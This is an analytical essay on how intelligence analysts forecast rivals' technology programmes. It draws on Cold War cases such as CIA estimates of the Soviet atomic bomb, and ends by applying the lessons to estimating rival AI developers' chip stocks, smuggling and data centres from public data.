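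Soviet work on small reactors to supply satellites with electricity also began in the 1950s, but it produced a working system. From 1965 the Soviets launched a series of spacecraft to test the propulsion and manoeuvres of a new radar satellite, which was designed to look for American aircraft carriers. By the end of 1971 they were routinely powering these satellites with a reactor of about 2.5 kilowatts, and they kept launching them until 1988. In 1970, an analyst who knew only that the Soviets had been working on nuclear power in space since the 1950s would have had no reason to expect more from one effort than the other. The test launches gave a reason to expect more from the satellite reactors.

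The rocket programme was not on track, but it had not exactly failed either. The CIA found Soviet claims about the fuel impressive and thought that a well-funded programme could realistically aim for a nuclear-powered flight to Mars in 2018. But the scientists said they had never had the money to move from developing technology to building a complete system. Many programmes are in this state, and they can last a long time because they cost too little for anyone to bother closing them.

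A programme may continue even after it is cancelled. Some of the scientists were working on a more ambitious rocket that would use a hot uranium plasma as its fuel. The Soviets reportedly cancelled this work in the 1980s because the cost and risk outweighed the likely benefit, but its supporters kept a small effort going and were planning a new experiment in 1990. The work's survival was evidence of little more than the scientists' enthusiasm.

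### When persistence paid off

Soviet anti-ship missiles are the best-known case of a long effort producing an effective weapon. The Soviet navy could not match American aircraft carriers, so it invested for years in missiles that aircraft, submarines and small boats could fire at the carriers. Egyptian boats sank the *Eilat* with these missiles, which ended the American complacency that Clark described.

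An analyst who argued from persistence alone would have been right about these missiles, but by the early 1960s there was much better evidence. The Soviets had put several types into service and were building boats to carry them, and they would soon sell some of those boats abroad. Few governments mass-produce a weapon and supply it to their allies if it doesn't work at all. The missiles were at level 9 on NASA's scale, while Sary Shagan had a mock-up that could not keep a satellite in view.

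Production shows that officials were willing to spend much more than the salaries of a research institute, and that the engineers had settled on a design. It does not prove that the weapon is good, because a government can order a mediocre one in large numbers for the sake of jobs or prestige.

### Signs that a programme is moving

The result in the example at the start depended mostly on whether officials were strict or lenient, so an analyst should look at how the rival has treated earlier failures. The Soviet record is mixed. The government cancelled its nuclear aircraft soon after the test flights, and after 19 flights it abandoned the bomber that *Aviation Week* had called nuclear-powered. Around 1980, by Velikhov's account, it also rejected a proposal for missile interceptors in space, although the designer had taken the idea directly to Brezhnev. These projects were large and expensive,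 or would have become so, and small research efforts were much less likely to be cancelled.

The United States wasn't much stricter about ending failing projects. In 1958 the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and a congressional committee blocked a decision to cancel the American nuclear aircraft program, which continued for nearly three more years. Mirror-imaging can therefore mislead an American analyst, who may assume that the Soviets would have cancelled a failing project and so credit them with more discipline than either country had.

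Expert criticism did not necessarily stop a project. After Reagan's speech, a Soviet commission under Velikhov concluded that the country was unlikely to deploy even prototypes of beam weapons before about 2000. According to Podvig, the arms industry pressed ahead anyway. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, likewise describes a clash between the scientists' advice and the interests of the design bureaus and ministries that built weapons. When the people who run a programme have so much influence over its reviews, outsiders can infer little about its results from its survival.

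An analyst should also check whether a programme still has its original goal. The Soviet Skif project, for example, began in 1976 with the aim of putting a laser into orbit to attack satellites.

| Date | What the Soviets planned or did |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Start work on a laser weapon for use against satellites |
| 1984 | With no suitable laser and no hardware, plan a demonstration craft with a laser from an aircraft programme |
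| 1985 | Bring the first flight forward from late 1987 to 1986, with a mock-up that has little working equipment |
| February 1987 | Cancel the tracking and laser-exhaust experiments because of arms-control talks |
| May 1987 | Launch the mock-up, which fails to reach orbit |
| September 1987 | Stop all work on the next spacecraft |

Skif lasted eleven years and ended with an 80-ton spacecraft on the launch pad, but the Soviets still did not have a laser that could do the job. The schedule had sped up because they had made the goal easier. An outsider who saw only the money, the dates and the launch would have thought the program was heading for success, especially since it seemed to bear out the CIA's forecast of a prototype space laser by the late 1980s.

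Some changes of goal are sensible, and the experiments of 1987 were cancelled for diplomatic rather than technical reasons. Repeated changes are suspicious when each new goal leaves out the part that was delaying the old one. If outsiders can work out which part is hardest, they should watch that part and largely ignore the rest. The hardest part was the laser for Skif and the shielding for the nuclear aircraft.

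Outsiders can sometimes see a project move from one kind of organisation to another even when they can't see its results. CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* explains that once the Soviets had approved a weapon for production, they normally developed it in a design bureau, not a research institute. A laser's move from an institute to a design bureau therefore probably meant that they had approved it for production. The move would not have been a foolproof sign, since a design bureau was also in charge of Skif, but it would have been more informative than another year of work at the same institute.

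An analyst can learn much more from such events than from continued funding. Suppose that a programme on track has a 40 percent chance of testing a complete weapon within five years, and a stalled one has a 5 percent chance. A test then has a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1 and raises the probability that the programme is on track from 30 percent to 77 percent. If there is no test, the probability falls to 21 percent. By comparison, five more years of funding under lenient officials moved it by only about 3 points.

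The Soviet laser work may have had a late successor. In December 2019, 55 years after the Soviet programme began, Russia declared a mobile laser called Peresvet operational. Hendrickx, in *Peresvet*, argues from documents that its purpose is to dazzle satellites. A forecast that a rival will eventually succeed is almost impossible to prove wrong, so Peresvet would be weak proof for someone who believed in 1985 that so much effort must lead to something. The CIA's paper was more useful because it gave dates, which made its forecast easier to test.

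## How is a date worked out, and how accurate have such dates been?

To put a date on a rival's technology, an analyst has to know how far the rival has already got and how long the rest will take:

completion date = date of the latest known milestone + time still needed

Analysts can use evidence about a rival to identify the milestone it has reached. The rival hasn't done the remaining work yet, so they usually estimate how long it will take from the experience of a country that has. American forecasters used this method to predict when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb. The task should have been fairly easy, because they had only one rival to worry about and already knew all the details of the technology, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. But the Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the date the CIA considered most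 probable.

### From a pilot reactor to January 1950

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, quotes the calculation. In a summary dated 1 June 1947, CIA analysts judged that the Soviets had made too little uranium metal to run more than "a very small pilot reactor", like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed that the Soviets would continue from there as fast as the Americans had. The first American bomb test took place in July 1945, about 31 months after that first reactor started, so the sum was:

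June 1947 + 31 months = January 1950

The analysts called this the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. The Soviets beat it by about four months.

The assumed pace was almost exactly right. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and the bomb test followed 32 months later. If the analysts had known when the reactor started, the same calculation would have given early August 1949, about three weeks before the test. American experience did offer a valid timeline for this stretch of the work, perhaps partly by luck, although Steury concludes that it "did not offer a valid timeline" for the Soviet project. The Soviets had poorer ore and a country to rebuild after the war, but they also had spies' reports, a published American account of the wartime project, captured German specialists, and the knowledge that a bomb could work.

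The January 1950 limit was the CIA's most accurate date, but the agency did not keep it.

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Not given | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
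| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury describes the estimates as becoming "more precise but less accurate". In 1946 the CIA called its attempt to look ten years ahead "at best educated guesswork" and gave a range that began only a few months after the true date. By 1948 it had settled on a date near the end of that range.

New evidence doesn't explain the change. In the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA's director told President Truman that nothing received since December had altered the argument, and that analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience. The analysts had learned that "the highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. This was some evidence that the programme was slow, although Stalin's alarm could also have led him to speed it up.

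The CIA's earliest date for a Soviet bomb seems to have moved from 1951 to mid-1950, but even that is unclear because the two estimates are compatible. In December the CIA was "almost certain" that the Soviets could not have a bomb before 1951, and in July it thought mid-1950 "remotely possible".

Other forecasters did worse. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 General Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the American bomb project, both thought the Soviets were a decade away from a bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves also predicted 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. British intelligence came closer, predicting January 1951.

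### Why uranium seemed to settle the question

Many of the CIA's analysts were physicists and engineers from the wartime bomb project, and they had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. But by March 1948 the agency's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union. The analysts turned to things they thought they could measure, above all uranium. They treated it as the limiting resource, the scarce input that sets the pace of a programme. Soviet scientists could not run a reactor without uranium, however good they were, and geologists had surveyed Soviet territory before the war.

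The United States controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium. Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 percent. An American and British trust bought up supplies in other countries, and from April 1946 Western governments restricted exports of equipment that might help the Soviets produce uranium.

These controls made analysts more confident. In March 1948 they judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because the plants could not get enough laboratory equipment. Steury finds that this judgement rested heavily on the assumption that the controls were working, and thinks the same belief probably explains why the CIA's forecasts slipped towards 1953. This reasoning is attractive to any government that controls something a rival needs, as the United States now does with advanced AI chips, but an estimate that assumes the controls are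 working can't be evidence that they are.

Poor ore was also less of an obstacle than it seemed. Miners had to dig 50 to 100 tons of Soviet ore to get a ton of uranium, compared with two tons of 50 percent ore. This was expensive, but a government that badly wanted a bomb could pay for it. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

The Soviets were also mining in countries they had occupied. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate puts Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, more than 80 percent of it from outside the Soviet Union, mainly Saxony and Czechoslovakia. A survey of Soviet territory could not have included this ore.

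Uranium reserves also affect the number of bombs a country can eventually build much more than the date of its first. When CIA analysts found in 1948 that they had underestimated Soviet reserves, they raised the number of bombs they expected the Soviets to have by 1955 but did not bring forward the most probable date of the first. This was logical, because ore still in the ground would not have made the first bomb come sooner. By the same reasoning, a shortage of such ore should not have delayed it much. In June 1947 the analysts had estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 436 tons of uranium. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb needed about 150 tons.

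By July 1949 analysts thought the Soviets probably had 1,325 tons of oxide, and they now saw heavy water, which some reactors use to slow down neutrons, as the limiting resource. They had proof of a large Soviet programme to make it. According to the State Department note, if the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Graphite can also slow down neutrons, but analysts had not heard "even low grade rumors" that the Soviets had any pure enough. In the note's words, a graphite reactor "cannot however be dismissed". The Soviets had in fact been running one since June 1948.

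The lack of rumours was weak evidence, because the Soviets hid this work well. *Cold War Atomic Intel* describes how they built their nuclear cities in dense forest far inside the country and left them off maps. The analysts did have one good indicator of progress, a finished chemical plant that looked like a plutonium extraction plant. They took it into account in the mid-1950 date, but they also thought the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. The State Department note described this estimate as the first to rest on reliable intelligence and not just educated guesses, but the Soviets tested their bomb eight weeks later.

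Analysts made a similar mistake with China in 1964. In August, satellite photographs showed that a test site at Lop Nor would be ready in about two months, according to the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares*. But the CIA gave more weight to its assumption that a Chinese bomb would use plutonium from a small reactor at Baotou, which could not produce enough until mid-1965. China tested an enriched uranium bomb on 16 October 1964, about when the test site was expected to be ready.

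### Thirty tons of calcium a month

The best evidence that the Soviets had plenty of uranium came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there told the Americans in Berlin that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that this was the lead he and his colleagues had been waiting for. The calcium was used to make uranium metal, because very pure calcium strips the other elements out of uranium compounds. The original report had mistakenly suggested that it served as a slowing agent in the production of atomic explosive.

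By mid-January the plant was shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. No other industry needed so much calcium of such purity.

It takes two calcium atoms to free one uranium atom, and a uranium atom weighs about six times as much as a calcium atom, so a ton of calcium can yield at most about three tons of uranium. In theory, the Soviets' thirty tons of calcium could therefore yield nearly 90 tons of uranium. Calculations at the time gave a more cautious figure of up to 60 tons a month. At that rate, the Soviets would have used up the uranium oxide they were thought to have in about seven months.

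In the June 1947 summary, the analysts worked out that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they argued that Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the Soviets had ambitious plans and that the work was going badly.

They could have reasoned the other way, treating the calcium orders as indirect evidence about the ore, because Soviet planners knew how much uranium they had and were unlikely to order far more calcium than they could use. Suppose an analyst had put the odds at four to one against the Soviets having plenty of uranium, and had thought such large orders ten times as likely if they had plenty as if they didn't. The odds would have become five to two in favour. A likelihood ratio of ten may be too high, since the Soviets controlled the plant and might have stockpiled calcium cheaply, but a ratio of four would still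 have brought the odds to one to one.

The evidence grew stronger after June. Shipping papers showed three rail cars of calcium leaving on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. A German physicist who had been there for a job interview had already described uranium production there. The CIA tested samples of the calcium and found them suitable for making uranium. Wartime aerial photographs of Bitterfeld supported the engineer's production figures. Yet the December estimate put the earliest date later than the June estimate had.

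Lowenhaupt blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists, may have trusted geological data more than reports from secret informants. Clark noticed the same prejudice in his colleagues. A month after the Soviet test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained that estimates of the uranium supply had relied entirely on prewar geology.

*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) puts more emphasis on organisation. During the war a single group under Groves had worked out that Germany was far behind in the race for a bomb. After the war the government broke up this system and scattered the analysts among several agencies. Leaders thought they had years to rebuild it, and poor intelligence reinforced that belief by making the Soviet bomb seem far off. The CIA's estimates office was also occupied with other problems, such as the Berlin blockade. It wrote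 about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. This may help explain why the estimated dates barely changed even as the evidence changed.

Soviet spying explains only part of the error. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified papers on the test, writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they might have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. That would have been after the CIA's earliest date of mid-1950, but still about two or three years before its most probable date. CIA analysts did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the American project, even in July 1950, five months after the British had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviets details of the bomb's design.

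### "Could" and "likely"

An American aircraft picked up fallout from the Soviet test on 3 September 1949. A CIA paper issued on 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In October the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that it had been wrong by only "a few months", presumably counting from its other date, mid-1950. The committee's chairman then read out the mid-1953 date, and one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". An agency that gives two dates can defend whichever proves closer, unless it has explained beforehand what each one means.

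The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (2001) defines its two dates more clearly. The first is when a country "could" test a long-range missile if it moved as fast as possible without significant delays. Engineers judge this date from the country's technology, industry and money, and often from the foreign help it gets. The second is when the country is "likely" to test, after allowing for technical problems, politics and budgets. The council considered countries much less likely to meet the "could" date than the "likely" one.

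The earliest possible date can be very unlikely. Suppose a missile needs five successive stages of work, and each has a one in three chance of going as fast as possible. The chance that all five do is 1 in 3⁵, or 1 in 243. A country should therefore almost never beat a "could" date that analysts have calculated properly. The Soviets beat their "could" date by about ten months in 1949, which shows that the analysts had misjudged what was possible.

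The council's forecasts from December 2001 can now be compared with events.

| Forecast in 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea's Taepo Dong-2 missile "may be ready" for a flight test | It first flew in July 2006 and failed. A version of it put a satellite into orbit in December 2012. |
| Most agencies: the United States will probably face North Korean intercontinental missiles before 2015 | North Korea first tested a missile it called intercontinental in July 2017. |
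| Iran could try to launch an intercontinental missile or space rocket around 2005, and is likely to do so between then and 2010 | Iran put a small satellite into orbit in February 2009, but had not tested an intercontinental missile by 2015. |
| One agency: Iran is unlikely to succeed in such a test until after 2015 | This was wrong for space rockets and right for missiles. |
| Most agencies: Iran could have a nuclear weapon by about 2010 | Iran had none by 2015. |
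| Iraq probably has a small hidden force of Scud-type missiles | Inspectors found none after the 2003 invasion. |

No country in the table beat its "could" date. The "likely" dates did less well. The one for Iran was right if a space rocket counts, although Iran's rocket was much too small to carry a warhead to America. North Korea was slower than the council expected, partly because it had suspended flight tests for political reasons, but a "likely" date should allow for such delays. The forecast that Iran "could" have a nuclear weapon by 2010 is almost impossible to disprove, because a country may be able to build a weapon without doing so. Several forecasts for Iraq depended on the United Nations lifting its restrictions within a few years, and the invasion made them impossible to test.

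Forecasts for the same programme can err in both directions. In early 2017, officials reportedly told President Trump that he would have at least four years to slow or stop North Korea's development of a missile that could hit an American city, according to an article by the political scientist Alex Bollfrass in Good Authority. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile less than six months after Trump took office. The 2001 forecast for this programme was more than two years too early, while the 2017 forecast was years too late.

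A forecast can also be correct without being useful. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India set off a nuclear explosion five years and four months later. Bollfrass, who describes the case in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, accepts that the prediction was literally correct. But the British had also promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test, and longer for a full-scale underground one, with an exception for a simple demonstration. India called its explosion peaceful, and the British gave no warning of it.

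### Do analysts usually overestimate or underestimate?

In the late 1950s American analysts greatly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have, and many Americans feared a "missile gap". In June 1961 the official estimate was 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. In September, after satellites had photographed more of the country, it fell to between 10 and 25, and the true number was smaller still. British analysts had seen much the same intelligence but made better estimates because they started from different assumptions. Those assumptions worked poorly for shorter-range Soviet missiles.

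Studies of many estimates disagree about which kind of error is more common. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, examined American assessments of 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons and found that the United States had overestimated nine. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that also covered 16 countries, found overestimates far more common than underestimates or correct estimates, and attributed this mainly to the influence of policy. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) surveyed forecasts by governments and independent experts and found that most were too pessimistic.

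Bollfrass found almost the opposite after years of work in government archives. In his Good Authority article, he writes that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. In his view, scholars and journalists get a poor impression of intelligence because they study famous failures such as Pearl Harbor, and official inquiries rarely investigate an estimate that was right. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran’s nuclear weapons “halt”* (2008) gives Libya as an example of a neglected success. Intelligence officers helped bring about Libya's decision in 2003 to give up nuclear weapons work, but this is far less well known than the failure in Iraq.

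Differences in which cases each study counts could explain much of the disagreement. Montgomery started with countries already under suspicion, which leaves out all those that analysts had correctly judged harmless. A long series of assessments has the opposite problem, because most countries never build a bomb. If 2 countries out of 40 have secret weapons programmes, an analyst who always answers "no" will be right 95 percent of the time, and every error will be an underestimate. Analysts who knew nothing could therefore achieve high accuracy with mostly underestimates. The European results suggest that the real task was harder than this, if those agencies assessed a similar mix of countries.

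How accurate the estimates seem also depends on when they are judged. In 2010 Montgomery doubted American warnings about a North Korean programme to enrich uranium. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The programme existed, though the warnings may have exaggerated its pace.

Miller (2021) gives the most detailed scores, for close to 200 American assessments between 1957 and 1966 of whether other countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent were correct. Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows that accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960. Only 43 percent of the judgements that analysts stated as certain in 1957 and 1958 came true, compared with 94 percent of those from 1960 to 1966. Most of the early errors were false alarms about countries that never sought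 a bomb.

Miller credits the improvement to learning from these early mistakes. New satellites are an unlikely explanation, because they mostly photographed other countries, and pictures of a reactor don't reveal what a government intends. But many countries in the sample were American allies such as West Germany and Japan, which were much easier to study than the Soviet Union. Miller also left out about a fifth of the assessments because words such as "might" made them impossible to score. And the study measures only whether analysts knew what countries wanted, so analysts who did very well could still have been years wrong about when those countries would have it.

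Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and, surprisingly, for those that relied heavily on imports. American and British intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buy equipment abroad, yet still underestimated Pakistan's progress. International inspections improved accuracy, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of declared plants. In his study of India and Argentina, analysts usually described current capabilities correctly but had far more trouble predicting future ones. More information about intentions did not reliably help.

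### Reasons to exaggerate

An analyst may have good reasons to give a date that is too early. In *Watching the Bear*, a former participant in the work explains that intelligence professionals sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case. They believed an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only make the country spend too much on defence.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each year by which a forecast is too late costs the country ten times as much as each year by which it is too early. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the analyst should choose a date that the rival has only a small chance of beating:

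chance of beating the date = cost of too early ÷ (cost of too early + cost of too late) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10)

This is about 9 percent. An honest, competent analyst who followed the rule perfectly would overestimate the rival ten times for every underestimate. The resulting date is sensible for having a defence ready but far too early to be the most probable date, so readers need to know which kind of date they have been given.

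This reasoning leaves out the risk, raised in *Watching the Bear*, that an exaggerated estimate would lead the United States to build more weapons and the Soviets to build more in response. Analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed, when the Soviets were partly reacting to what the United States did.

Forecasts of the Soviet bomb gave dates that were too late, even though they were meant to be cautious. According to the State Department note, military planners used these estimates and placed a "premium on being safe", so analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. A safety margin doesn't help much when analysts are wrong about how far the rival has already got.

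Agencies that want a weapon of their own have a further reason to exaggerate, as they did with the nuclear-powered bomber. Governments can also distort an estimate by making their views plain. In 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, but Iraq no longer had an active programme. Porter, a journalist and historian, blames a policy climate in which everyone took such programmes for granted. Iraq also encouraged suspicion by being deliberately vague about its weapons, apparently to deter Iran.

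Analysts had another reason to fear the worst about Iraq, because they had badly underestimated it before. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a large secret effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Few analysts had thought to look for this method because the Americans had used it in the 1940s and given it up as inefficient. The 2002 estimate may have been an overcorrection. Bollfrass found something similar in India, where analysts failed to predict the 1974 explosion and then overestimated how eager India was for an arsenal. American estimates of Soviet missiles shifted in the opposite direction, from far too high in the late 1950s to too low for much of the 1960s. But these are all well-known failures, so they may make overcorrection look more common than it is.

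Some errors come from ordinary overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports tests on about 2,000 national security officials, who had biases common among the public. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

Analysts can also give their uncertainty as a number. Zeckhauser (2017) and his co-authors rounded 888,328 numerical geopolitical forecasts to match common phrases for probability, including some that intelligence agencies recommend. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. In 1948 a CIA analyst could have written that the Soviets had a 10 percent chance of a bomb by mid-1950 and a 50 percent chance by mid-1953. The forecast would still have been poor, but Truman would have known what "remotely possible" meant, and Hillenkoetter could not have chosen afterwards which date to defend.

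## What can outsiders see of a rival AI developer?

Outsiders can't see a company's unreleased AI models, so they mostly look at what the company needs to build them, above all AI chips. Only a few factories can make the best chips, and running large numbers of these chips takes big buildings and a lot of electricity. Many analysts therefore treat chips as the limiting resource for AI, much as the CIA treated uranium for the Soviet bomb.

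### Counting chips from company accounts

Many analysts use chip counts from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI. Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of an H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. A Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast therefore counts as 2.3.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch's data to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. The units they call chips are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total.

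These figures start with chipmakers' sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates these sales from revenue, prices, companies' remarks to investors and press reports. Most of its estimates have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its main chips.

Epoch then works out who bought the chips. For China, it relies partly on the type of chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Chinese customers bought the vast majority of Huawei's AI chips and of the models that Nvidia and its competitor AMD designed to comply with American export controls. The 1.12 million figure is a national total, so it doesn't show how many chips individual companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba have.

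AI developers often use chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how many chips developers use, regardless of who owns them, but so far it covers only five large American developers. Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch often has to infer the number from their electricity use or spending.

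The counts also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would rise from 20.2 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 50 million by the end of 2026.

### What export controls did to China's stock

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power had been falling, and by the end of 2025 they owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American cloud companies.

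During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. CIA analysts had assumed that controls on uranium equipment were working, but Epoch AI also considered what would happen if the controls on memory chips failed. It calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, Huawei would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

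A change in American policy could make a bigger difference. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), considers what would happen if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. It estimates that the chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the 1.12 million figure would rise to more than 4 million.

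The controls also made China's stock of chips harder to count. While Nvidia could sell the H20, outsiders could estimate that China had bought almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. When legal sales stopped, buyers had more reason to turn to smugglers, whose sales don't appear in published accounts.

### Estimating the smuggled chips

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, judged that few chips were reaching China illegally but expected smuggling to grow. Smuggling did grow, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

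Epoch made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips that had left legitimate channels according to indictments and news reports, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases, its central estimate was 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by how much each one probably sold, and got 700,000.

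Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, though their indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations on Epoch's list in court.

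The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. Epoch allows for that whole range and uses a central rate of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its two methods agree fairly closely, but that is only modestly reassuring because some of the same chips probably appear in both.

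Other evidence points the same way but doesn't narrow the range much. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Such gaps can also have innocent causes. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips explicitly mentioned in six months of government records and trade data, so its figure is a minimum.

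Adding the smuggled chips to the 1.12 million raises China's share of the world's stock at the end of 2025 from 5.5 percent to about 9 percent, with a range of 7 to 13 percent. Epoch's newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production to trace where chips have gone since 2022. It puts 72 percent of the computing power in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The two estimates of China's share are close, though they cover different periods.

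Neither includes computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) judges that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, a count of the chips Chinese companies openly own would miss almost half of what they can use.

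### Data centres from above

AI chips produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on the roof. Satellites can photograph it, along with the rows of backup generators and the substation that connects the site to the grid. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts turn the size and number of cooling units into an estimate of electrical power, and the power into a number of chips:

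computing power supply = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = computing power supply ÷ power per chip, including its share of other equipment

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

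Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. It now expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch adjusted its model partly to fit the same sites it used for testing, so its errors at other sites may be larger.

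American permits add details that satellite images don't show. Backup generators pollute the air, so a company usually needs a permit for them. The application may give the generators' number and capacity, the owner, and how many buildings the company plans. Plans change, however, and many places publish much less. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated Epoch's data on China as a minimum and left China out of their chart of planned sites because there was too little information. A Chinese analyst can probably learn more about America's plans from public records than an American analyst can about China's.

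Epoch AI's *Data Centers* catalogue lists 96 sites, most of them in the United States. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the catalogue covered 46 percent of the AI computing power in operation, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten had earlier reported that the listed sites housed 15 percent of the world's AI chips, but Epoch has added many more sites since then.

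Outsiders can learn about a Chinese AI developer from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to follow the construction of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia.

| Date | What the images showed | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Workers clearing the land | 0 |
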